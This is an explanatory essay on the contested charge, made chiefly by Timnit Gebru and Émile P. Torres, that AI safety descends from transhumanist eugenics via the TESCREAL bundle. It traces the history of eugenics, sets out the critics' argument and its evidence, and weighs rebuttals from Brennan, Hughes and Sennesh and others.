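# The charge that AI safety descends from transhumanist eugenics

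## The charge and the terms it uses

Critics of AI safety charge that its ideas descend from transhumanist eugenics. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the present human limits of lifespan, mind and body. The critics say that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that AI safety grew out of it and inherited the eugenicists' prejudices along with the ideas. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres gave the charge its best-known form. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also presents their view that AI developers use the language of safety to evade accountability for the harm their systems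 do now.

### Eugenics

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton, an English statistician and a cousin of Charles Darwin, argued that natural selection had stopped weeding out the weak, that paupers and criminals were multiplying dangerously fast, and that the ablest people married late and had few children. Eugenicists later called such a supposed decline in a population's hereditary quality *dysgenic*, a word some writers still use. Galton proposed deliberate selection as the remedy, and in 1883 he named it eugenics, from the Greek for "well-born". The encyclopedia article *Eugenics, History of* describes two forms: negative eugenics, which would discourage supposedly inferior people from having children, and positive eugenics, which would encourage the most capable to have them early and often.

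Definitions of eugenics generally describe a programme for improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children, but their wording varies. Koch, in *Eugenics*, thinks it varies too much for any definition to be authoritative, and Galton himself gave two quite different ones. His 1883 definition describes a contest in which science gives "the more suitable races or strains of blood a better chance of prevailing". In *Eugenics* (1904), an address to the Sociological Society in London, he spoke of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race", and added those that develop such qualities to the best advantage. That would cover much of modern prenatal medicine, and arguably schooling. The American biologist Charles Davenport's definition, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Eugenics*, was narrower: "the improvement of the human race by better breeding". People who agree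 on every fact about transhumanism can therefore still disagree about whether it is eugenics, with each side citing a definition from one of the founders of eugenics.

In the United States, negative eugenics became law. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation statute in 1907, and some thirty states had one at some point. Many kept their laws well into the 1970s, as Lorish observed in *The New Eugenics* (2014). In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had confined in an institution as "feeble-minded". The Court has never formally overruled the decision. California alone sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979, according to Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Estimates for the whole country exceed 60,000.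 The Nazis forcibly sterilised more than 400,000 people, according to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*.

Britain, where the eugenics movement began, never passed a sterilisation law. The House of Commons rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931, and a government committee recommended the same measure in 1934 without effect. But the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 let the authorities confine people they judged defective, which kept many of them from having children. The coercion most people associate with the word "eugenics" happened largely outside Britain. This matters to the genealogy because Julian Huxley, the biologist whom critics identify as the link between eugenics and transhumanism, was British.

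Gebru and Torres divide the history into two waves. First-wave eugenics ran from Galton to about the middle of the twentieth century, though Gebru and Torres, as Jaiswal summarizes them in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), date its decline to the 1970s. It worked on whole populations over many generations, often through the state. In second-wave or liberal eugenics, parents or patients would choose privately to use genetic engineering and other technology to improve a child, or themselves, within a single generation. Torres holds that the waves differ mainly in method. Defenders of enhancement reply that its methods are what made the old eugenics monstrous, and some would say that a practice without coercion and a plan for the population is not eugenics. Using the phrase "second-wave eugenics" therefore means taking a side in this dispute.

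### Transhumanism and the rest of the acronym

Supporters and critics of transhumanism also define it differently. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay hostile to the charge, describes it as a belief in developing and using technologies that would give people anything from indefinitely long lives to echolocation. Susan B. Levin, a philosopher at Smith College and a critic of transhumanism, says its goal is "posthumans" who surpass human beings categorically, above all in reasoning and lifespan. In an interview with Ebbets, *The Debate Over Transhumanism* (2021), she says that transhumanists see being human as only a way station. Levin's definition makes transhumanism sound much more like eugenics than Brennan's does, because the goal she describes is to create beings other than humans rather than to give people more abilities and longer lives.

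Transhumanism is the T in TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven movements they treat as one overlapping bundle. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists of the modern period, active from the late 1980s around Max More's Extropy Institute and an email list. Singularitarians focus on the singularity, usually the moment when an AI system begins to improve itself and soon far surpasses human intelligence. Cosmists look forward to settling space and re-engineering the universe. The name "Cosmism" goes back to nineteenth-century Russia, but Gebru and Torres mean the modern version developed by Ben Goertzel, the researcher whose 2007 book popularised the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

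Rationalism here means the rationalist community, which formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong and tries to reason with fewer mistakes. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism came out of effective altruism, and the word dates from 2017. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's definition, by which longtermists hold that changing the distant future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time".

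In a public conversation in July 2023, available as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it. Gebru was more guarded about the "REAL" part of the acronym (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). She said it does not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She found a utilitarian urge to maximise something in all seven ideologies. Her concession is considerable, because if a person can be an effective altruist without being a transhumanist, then a charge of descent through transhumanism does not automatically apply to every effective altruist who works on AI.

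### AI safety, AI ethics and the people involved

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the present harms of AI systems, such as bias, exploitation and concentrated power. Gebru comes from this field. She co-founded the nonprofit Black in AI and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) recounts that Google fired her in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR. According to Torres's *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres was active from 2009 to 2019 in the movement they now attack, and a 2023 survey ranked them sixth among the most prolific contributors to the literature on existential risk. Torres therefore knows the people and the texts as an insider, but also takes part in the dispute.

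An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the Extropians' discussions in the 1990s, introduced the term in 2002 and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres argues that AI safety came out of the study of existential risk, which in turn "directly grew out of" the TESCREAL movement. Torres also says that Yudkowsky played a pivotal part in developing and popularising the new field. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, at first looked forward to the singularity but later came to think it might kill everyone.

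Torres limits this account to AI safety as people traditionally conceived it. The name now covers much more. Silva, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), applies the charge to AI safety by name and uses the term in two senses. One is a community with shared commitments, methods and sources of money. The other is research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that the share on AI safety in the second sense rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, for a total of 2,182 papers. A claim that is true of a few dozen people on a mailing list around 2000 may be false of the people who wrote those papers. The charge was originally aimed at the drive to *build* AGI, and Gebru and Torres's paper brought in AI safety as part of that drive.

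### How the charge took shape

The claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics comes from bioethics and predates the acronym by years. Smith College's page *Susan B. Levin* lists her 2018 chapter, "Creating a Higher Breed: Transhumanism and the Prophecy of Anglo-American Eugenics". In the 2021 interview, Levin said that Anglo-American eugenics may be transhumanism's closest antecedent, and that the ties between them go well beyond Huxley launching the word "transhumanism". She was criticizing the biological enhancement of human beings, and Gebru and Torres later extended the argument to AI.

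In 2022 Torres came across a 1996 email in which Bostrom claimed on the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Bostrom heard that someone was searching the archive and republished the email himself in January 2023, with an apology. Torres's first article on longtermism and eugenics followed on 23 January. On 15 February Gebru told an audience at Stanford that AGI "has roots in first wave eugenics". The acronym TESCREAL was in public use by March. Truthdig reported that by the summer the investor Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. The paper came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

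The email is the best-known evidence for the charge, but the charge did not begin with it. Torres was already working on a series about longtermism and eugenics, and the email was only background in the article as first planned. Gebru had approached Torres about a paper on eugenic thought in the AGI movement. The acronym was a by-product of that paper, because the two needed a shorter way to list the movements that people like Bostrom belonged to.

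### Five links

The charge is really five claims, which people tend to accept or reject together:

1. Eugenicists created transhumanism.
2. The transhumanist movement of the 1990s inherited eugenic ideas from them.
3. AI safety came out of that movement.
4. Eugenic attitudes persist in and around AI safety.
5. All this counts against AI safety's arguments about the risks of AI.

Claims 1 to 3 form a line of descent, so the argument fails if the line breaks at any point. It can also fail even if each movement influenced the next. Suppose that eugenicists gave transhumanism its name and its hope of directing evolution, and that transhumanists gave AI safety an email list and the habit of taking superintelligent machines seriously. Nothing of Galton's would then have reached AI safety, because the things transhumanists passed on were not the things they had received from eugenicists. Showing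 descent requires identifying something that passed from eugenics to transhumanism and tracing it from there to AI safety.

The movement's present attitudes are a separate matter from its ancestry. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres presents the genealogy alongside longtermists' connections to people who have expressed racist or ableist views, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A programmer who has never heard of Huxley may come to believe in "human biodiversity" (HBD), the label used by people who hold that average differences between races, including in IQ, are largely genetic. A movement with eugenicist founders may also abandon all of their opinions. Two recent practices complicate the distinction between ancestry and present attitudes. One is pronatalism, the advocacy of higher birth rates, and the other is the selection of embryos by polygenic score, which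 predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Both invite comparison with Galton's programme, whether or not anyone involved got the idea from him.

The fifth claim is about reasoning, and history alone cannot establish it. Judging a claim true or false merely by its origin is the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here refers to origins, not genes). Whether an AI system would escape human control does not depend on who first thought of the danger. Still, origins may be a fair reason to check a judgement more carefully, or to ask whose interests a research programme has left out. Silva argues partly in this way, and takes the field's roots to explain why racial harm falls outside the scope of AI safety.

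### What would show descent

Gebru said in the 2023 conversation that she had expected something indirect but found "a direct link to eugenics". Four kinds of evidence could support this claim. The same people may have been active in both movements. Later writers may acknowledge that they read and learned from earlier ones. An institution, with its journal or its money, may pass from one movement to the next. Or a particular doctrine may carry over and continue to influence the later movement.

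These can easily occur separately, as the American campaigns against alcohol and for women's suffrage show. The two movements shared prominent members. Susan B. Anthony worked for temperance before she worked for the vote, and Frances Willard, who led the country's largest women's temperance organisation, campaigned for both. But Anthony's case for the vote rested on equal citizenship and did not depend on any claim about drink. The main suffrage associations were not renamed temperance societies, and the suffragists' founding text, the Declaration of Sentiments of 1848, followed the model of the Declaration of Independence. A historian who had only the membership lists would find a real connection between the movements but could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

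Shared people are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are the weakest evidence in a small subculture, where everyone eventually meets. Torres's sketch of Bostrom relies largely on such connections. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, knew Goertzel well, and ran an institute that shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. These facts place him in several movements but do not show which beliefs he took from one to another. Similar doctrines are better evidence, although people can reach them independently, as Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. Levin's parallels, such as the wish to replace Darwinian selection with "rational control", are therefore some evidence of descent, but they would be much stronger if the later writers had said where they got the idea.

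## The case that AI safety continues eugenics

Gebru and Torres began by asking, in a question Jaiswal quotes, "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" In their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they answered that the values behind the race come largely from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They mainly criticize the people building AGI, but they include AI safety because they think those who warn about AGI belong to the same movement as those who build it.

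Gebru and Torres draw on the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on AGI projects and the money that connects them, and the work of historians of eugenics and transhumanism. The writings are good evidence of what the founders of AGI wanted, and the reporting is good evidence of who paid for it. They rely mostly on the historians for the earliest part of the story, from Galton to the first transhumanists.

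### The argument in steps

Put as numbered premises and in its strongest form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. First-wave eugenicists wanted to breed better human beings, and some of them concluded that humanity should go further and transcend itself. That idea is transhumanism.
2. From the late 1980s, modern transhumanists pursued the same goal by second-wave methods. They put their hopes in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI.
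3. The other movements in the TESCREAL bundle grew out of transhumanism or alongside it. They share members, funders, a vision of the future and the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence.
4. People from these movements started the race to build AGI, and they started it to bring about a posthuman future.
5. So the race to build AGI carries on a eugenic project, whatever individual engineers believe.
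6. The people who fear AGI come from the same movements and want the same future. They differ from the builders mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.
7. So AI safety is part of the same project, and talk of safety helps companies avoid answering for the harm they do now.

The connection is close because the goal moved from better humans to something beyond humans. In the 2023 conversation that Truthdig transcribed, Torres said the eugenicists themselves asked why, if selective breeding could produce the best possible human beings, they should stop there. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres more bluntly called early transhumanism "eugenics on steroids". If Torres is right, transhumanism was a branch of eugenics from the start and not a later movement with similar hopes, though that depends on what Huxley and his contemporaries thought.

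According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, but hold that the ideologies drive the race anyway. They therefore do not accuse every AI engineer of being a eugenicist, and showing that a particular engineer has never read Bostrom does not refute them. But because the workforce's beliefs cannot count for or against the claim, the evidence has to come from founders and funders.

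### Four shared properties

The case depends heavily on treating seven movements as one, and Gebru and Torres give four reasons for doing so. One is that the movements share ancestry and members. Gebru and Torres argue that every ideology in the bundle has close ties to transhumanism, so all of them have "a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". People such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also fall under several of the seven headings.

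Gebru and Torres also point to a pairing of paradise and apocalypse, which they compare to religion. In this view, an AGI with the right values would solve all our problems, and one without them would bring doom by default. In the 2023 conversation, Gebru called the bundle a secular religion that suits billionaires very well, because its message to them is to spend their money on saving humanity and not to worry about the people they exploit.

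The remaining similarity in outlook is prejudice, and the argument depends on it. Ranking people by their worth is eugenic in a sense that would trouble most people, while wanting to live to two hundred is not. Defenders of second-wave eugenics say that they have left the old prejudices behind. Gebru and Torres doubt this, pointing to approval of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, within the bundle, and to a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the first eugenicists.

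Finally, Gebru and Torres point to eight current and former billionaires who hold these ideologies or share the techno-utopian vision, and who have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. They draw the bundle's boundaries widely enough to include both Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have paid for a good deal of AI safety research, and Marc Andreessen, who regards such research as an obstacle to progress. Gebru and Torres see this as a disagreement within one movement, but critics of the acronym take such disagreements as evidence that there is no single movement.

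### Goertzel and the "direct link"

Gebru took up the subject out of irritation. More than ten years before the 2023 conversation, someone told her about an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel had given the keynote and said that AI was the most important thing to work on. The argument was that so many people may live in the future that even a tiny chance of a superintelligence wiping us out outweighs everything else. She thought this was ridiculous, but the people who believed it were on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. Then DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came along, with money behind them. By 2023, she said, she felt that these people were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

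Gebru had already seen eugenic undertones in AI research, but Goertzel surprised her. She read the 2007 book on AGI that he edited with Cassio Pennachin, and then his *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's popular introduction to Gebru and Torres's paper, quotes Goertzel's predictions that humans will merge with technology, that people who give up their bodies and upload their minds will be able to live indefinitely, and that our descendants will learn to engineer spacetime. Goertzel's stated aim was "transhuman AGI". Gebru took this to mean posthumans "that are not even human", and concluded that the link to eugenics was direct.

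Goertzel's words are good evidence that an early promoter of AGI wanted it for transhumanist reasons. The connection also extends to today's companies, since Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had earlier worked for Goertzel and suggested the term AGI to him. But the direct link Gebru found is between AGI and transhumanism. To connect AGI to eugenics as well, one must either count transhumanism itself as eugenics, which Torres calls uncontroversial and many transhumanists would dispute, or show that Goertzel took something from the eugenicists. The quoted passages do not show that he did. *TESCREAL*, a reference-work entry by Torres, traces the movement both to twentieth-century eugenics and to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism.

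### From building AGI to making it safe

Yudkowsky thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, while others want to build it as fast as possible. Torres argued in 2023 that these "doomers" and "accelerationists" belong to one movement because they have the same picture of a good future. In that future, people become digital, vastly increase their intelligence, settle space and live forever. According to Torres, the two groups disagree about how likely AGI is to kill us before we get there.

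Gebru calls the utopia and the apocalypse two sides of the same coin, and she thinks the history of the companies supports this. Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk and others, who founded OpenAI to make AGI safe and beneficial. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which took hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and, according to Gebru, announced his own AI company the next day. He actually announced it in July, but he had registered it two weeks before the letter came out, which supports her argument about as well.

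People who feared AGI have repeatedly ended up building it. This history is hard to dismiss, and an argument based on it doesn't require any theory about eugenics. The argument is much weaker against people who stayed out of the companies, and weaker still against those who want the companies to stop.

Gebru and Torres also accuse the companies of using safety as a shield. They argue that a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can describe itself as protecting humanity's future while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. Gebru's example was the Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing material out of ChatGPT's output. One of them said that five months of the work left him in such a state that he lost his family. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro point to the frameworks in which AI developers set out what would make them stop or take precautions. Most of these have no threshold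 for racial or other discriminatory harm, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called machines overtaking us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

If companies do use safety in this way, that is a serious complaint against them. But the tactic would be just as useful to a company whose founders had never heard of transhumanism, so it is not evidence that AI safety descends from transhumanist eugenics. It also has little bearing on whether Hinton is right.

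### Systems that people can test

In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Gebru and Torres contrast systems that have specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods, with "undefined systems like 'AGI'", which nobody can properly test for safety. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has one task, so a hospital can check how often it fails on patients like its own. OpenAI's charter, as Globaia quotes it, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is hard to imagine a set of tests for such systems, because nobody can list their uses.

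Gebru and Torres call such systems unscoped, and they apply the criticism to existing chatbots as well as to AGI. They say these systems use enormous amounts of energy and need datasets so large that their builders are less likely to document or understand them, and that the resulting harm falls mostly on marginalised people. They therefore urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". In the 2023 conversation, Gebru also called for companies to disclose their training data and to get people's consent before using their work.

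This is a safety argument in its own right, and much of it would be familiar to AI safety researchers who worry that tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in a general system. But Gebru and Torres would stop building such systems, while much of AI safety research is about finding ways to test and control them. One can accept their proposal without accepting the genealogy. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is a partial example. It rejects AGI as a goal for the field, starting from researchers' disagreement about what AGI is, and cites Gebru and Torres only among several works that question the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

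### Digital eugenics

Torres has since extended the argument from prejudice between groups of people to the replacement of humanity. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) wrote that the old eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate others, whereas transhumanists want a new species to take over from all of us. Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean the variety of transhumanism that gives up biology, which excludes Thiel because he wants to keep his body. Some adherents hope to upload their own minds to computers, including Altman, who signed up with a startup called Nectome to have his brain preserved. Others want to build autonomous AIs and let them inherit the world. Torres cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued that we should eventually "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

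Torres also distinguishes two kinds of human extinction: *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out, and *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. A person who counts posthumans as human can sincerely promise to prevent human extinction and still not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappears.

In October 2025 Torres used this distinction against AI safety in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Torres accuses them of hiding that they want to build it later, and cites a footnote in a 2024 report from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saying that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic".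 Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about one another and enjoy their existence. Yudkowsky added that we do not face this choice.

In another conversation, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones, and compared it to deliberately having a disabled child. Of all the material in the review, this comes closest to eugenics as Galton understood it, because it is about which children people ought to have. Even here, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting people already alive refuse any upgrade to their brains, which fits badly with Torres's claim that he wants our species gone. His other remarks are about what should come after humanity. Calling those remarks eugenics stretches the word from human heredity to any preference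 for superior beings. Under that broader definition, the genealogy hardly matters, because Torres could support the charge of digital eugenics with Yudkowsky's own statements, without mentioning Huxley.

Torres makes the charge but still takes the danger seriously. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable ASI would probably kill everyone, although they do not think anyone is close to building one. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres thinks people could never control an ASI, and wants a permanent ban. Gebru had a different emphasis in 2023, telling the audience, "don't buy into this super intelligence hype".

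### Torres's 2026 account of AI safety

In *AI Safety, Explained*, from September 2026, Torres traces AI safety to the early transhumanists, who hoped that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would take them to a posthuman utopia among the stars, but realised that the same technologies could destroy everyone. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that people give up whole fields of research. In Torres's account, Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because it meant giving up the utopia too. So they set out to make the technologies safe enough to use, and came to regard ASI as the most important of them.

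Torres then argues from definitions. Bostrom's term "existential risk", on Torres's reading, covers anything that would prevent the posthuman utopia. "Alignment", the central problem of AI safety, means ensuring that ASI does not cause an existential catastrophe. On these definitions, an aligned ASI delivers the utopia. Since Torres expects our species to die out in that utopia, they conclude that the field's original aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist".

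The reading of Bostrom has some basis. His 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four classes and describes three of them by what goes wrong on the way to posthumanity or after it arrives. But the remaining class is the sudden extinction of intelligent life, which is where Bostrom puts a badly programmed superintelligence. A person can work to prevent that without wanting a posthuman future. The definitions show what Bostrom hoped for, and perhaps what Yudkowsky hoped for, but people who later took up the word "alignment" need not share those hopes.

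The prediction that our species would die out matters even more. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", on which posthumans should take our place, from a "coexistence view", on which they should live beside us. Torres thinks coexistence is wildly implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and could put the resources we consume to better use. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Calling people in his position pro-extinctionist therefore confuses what they want with what Torres expects to happen. Torres may be right about the outcome, but the reasoning is almost the same as that of the doomers, who argue that beings much more capable than we are, with no need of us, would not keep us around for long.

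The meaning of TESCREAL has shifted too. In 2024 it stood for seven ideologies with a shared genealogy. Torres now describes it as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley that also points to the worldview's history. By this definition, anyone who accepts the worldview is a TESCREAList, wherever the worldview came from. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, from November 2026, Torres, who is now setting up an institute to oppose the movement, says that every major company in the ASI race "directly emerged" from it and that none of them began for profit. The best recent support for this claim is a *New York Times* profile of Amodei, which Torres (2026) quotes at length in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*. In 2007 Amodei was telling a friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A genealogy needs this kind of evidence that a founder had read an earlier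 writer, but it connects Amodei to Kurzweil, not to Galton.

### Other critics who use the argument

Some critics had applied the charge to safety research before the paper came out. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some people in AI ethics traced all concern about alignment to eugenics, and that some thought this undermined the field's moral and intellectual legitimacy. By October 2026 the acronym had reached student journalism. Mathur (2026) used it in *P(doom)* to explain AI safety to readers at Imperial College London.

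Silva and Oduro make the most ambitious use of it. They blame the field's eugenic roots for placing racial harm outside its scope, and they set out to measure the extent of that exclusion. They stated in advance what results would count against them. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mention race and none mentions Black communities. Only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

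Part of this result comes from how they sorted the papers. Their language models had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would count as ethics and not as safety. That almost guarantees that no safety paper would have race as its main subject. The sorting does not explain why so few safety papers mention race at all, which is a real finding about what the field pays attention to. Still, two fields that had divided the work between them would produce much the same numbers, whether or not AI safety descended from eugenics.

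In *Disabling Intelligences* (2025), Rua M. Williams makes the related argument that "eugenic logics" shape both the technology we build and the problems we expect it to solve. Williams uses the term for values that separate worthy from unworthy lives by race, class, gender, sexuality and disability. This argument requires evidence of those values in present-day systems, but it does not require showing that they came from transhumanism.

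## The case that the genealogy is wrong

Critics of the acronym TESCREAL mostly object to grouping seven movements together. Brennan, the best known of these critics, wrote an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* that does not discuss eugenics, the gravest part of the charge. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about this, Brennan replied that a passage on eugenics had been cut from the article "for flow" and moved to a blog.

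The reader had guessed that the eugenics argument was about funding. On this guess, longtermists sometimes redirect money from the global poor to well-off people who might work on the far future. Because those who gain are mostly white and those who lose mostly are not, longtermism could unintentionally favour some genetic groups. The reader withdrew the guess when someone explained that Torres probably meant transhumanism. The worry about funding is still serious, and it doesn't depend on whether AI safety descends from transhumanist eugenics.

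### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Brennan grants that the acronym is useful because it draws attention to shared assumptions that an outsider can easily miss. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who argue for delay are responsible for deaths. But they can only have this argument because both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that will matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

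Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree about very little, both want to elect their leaders, criticise them freely and live under the same laws as everyone else. "Liberal democracy" is a good name for what they share, but nobody would infer a person's opinion on gun control from the fact that they are a liberal democrat. Brennan thinks Torres makes this sort of mistake by treating anyone who accepts one idea in the bundle as accepting the others. An effective altruist may believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still reject transhumanism.

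The comparison mostly holds, but most Republicans and Democrats believe in liberal democracy as well as taking it for granted when they argue. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think our descendants should settle the galaxy, Torres can fairly attribute that belief to both of them, but not to everyone in the debate, because a person can fear AI based on the first three assumptions alone. Those three are predictions or claims of fact. Only the fourth is about what should happen, so if any of the four contains a eugenic ideal, it must be that one.

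Torres has answered this objection twice. In an FAQ posted around the time Brennan's essay appeared, in June 2024, Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the letters in TESCREAL is a "TESCREAList", and said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare would not count. A forum reader who had followed Torres's work thought that Brennan's description was accurate and that Torres was now being more careful. Another reader thought the essay was a good reply to Torres but a weaker one to other people who use the label.

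In the second answer, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* (2026), Torres counts someone as a TESCREAList only if they believe that we ought to create a posthuman species, but adds that Gebru may see it differently. This condition makes the label clearer, and with it Torres grants much of what Brennan asked for. Effective altruists and safety researchers who fear AI and reject transhumanism are outside the movement by Torres's test.

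Torres thinks such people are rare in Silicon Valley, writing that "nearly everyone" there is a transhumanist and that many don't bother with the word, just as nobody announces that they believe the Earth is round. A reader on LessWrong, where Torres also posted the piece, guessed that 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley are transhumanists, and fewer than 20% of employees at tech companies. Neither cites a survey. Torres argues that a transhumanist in the Valley probably believes in the singularity, that someone who believes in the singularity probably expects digital posthumans to colonise the universe, and that someone who expects that probably wants to bring it about by building artificial superintelligence. But if each step holds for four in five people, only about half of the transhumanists would hold all three views.

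### How far away to stand

Torres also asks the reader to imagine a large wall map of ideologies. Up close, the seven movements occupy different places, but from across the room they merge into one cluster. Gebru and Torres are more than five feet away from it on the map. Torres says people inside the cluster insist on the gaps between them out of the "narcissism of small differences".

Brennan and Torres agree about what a distant observer, such as Brennan's peasant, would see. That view explains why so many founders of AI companies talk about digital minds filling the galaxy, but it is a poor guide to what they want governments to do. Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, an accelerationist known online as Beff Jezos, and finds only one significant difference between their worldviews. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to share our values and would stop research until somebody knows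 how to achieve that, while Verdon would build it as soon as possible. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, everyone's life depends on this difference. It looks small only to someone who thinks the two futures are about equally bad, as Torres more or less does.

A related complaint is that the acronym lets one member's opinions stand for everyone's. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote in 2023 that it allows critics to treat a complicated set of ideas as a single thing, and then attack it "based on the ideas of one member of the group". The acronym's origin gives this complaint some support. It began as shorthand for people like Bostrom, who fits nearly every label. Few people have belonged to so many of these movements, so the acronym will mislead when a critic applies it to somebody who fits only one label.

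Cosmism is the part of TESCREAL that puzzles people most. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in 2024 that he had never met a cosmist, though he was supposedly great friends with them. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism and points out that without it the acronym could spell REALEST. Torres considers modern cosmism nearly identical to longtermism, apart from longtermism's more explicit utilitarian ethics, and so would presumably say that Habryka has met plenty of cosmists under another name. Torres includes cosmism because of Goertzel, who worked for a time at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. That makes Goertzel part of the history of AGI, but it is very weak evidence that Habryka's friends are cosmists.

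### The conspiracy objection

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attack the acronym from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published it on 12 June 2023, ten months before Gebru and Torres's paper came out. Hughes directs the institute, a think tank he founded with Bostrom in 2004, so he too is a party to the dispute. Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University.

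Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of these philosophies, "and certainly of the elites in question". But they object to how Gebru and Torres link people who hold futurist ideas to support for eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. They argue that this produces a story about a Silicon Valley cabal promoting a single toxic bundle of ideas, and that such stories always mislead. A better history, in their view, would show that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing. They also fear that condemning all of the philosophies discourages people from thinking about humanity's future just when new technologies make such thinking urgent.

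The two returned to the subject in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the politics podcast Bungacast. They discussed what is wrong with the acronym, as well as the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

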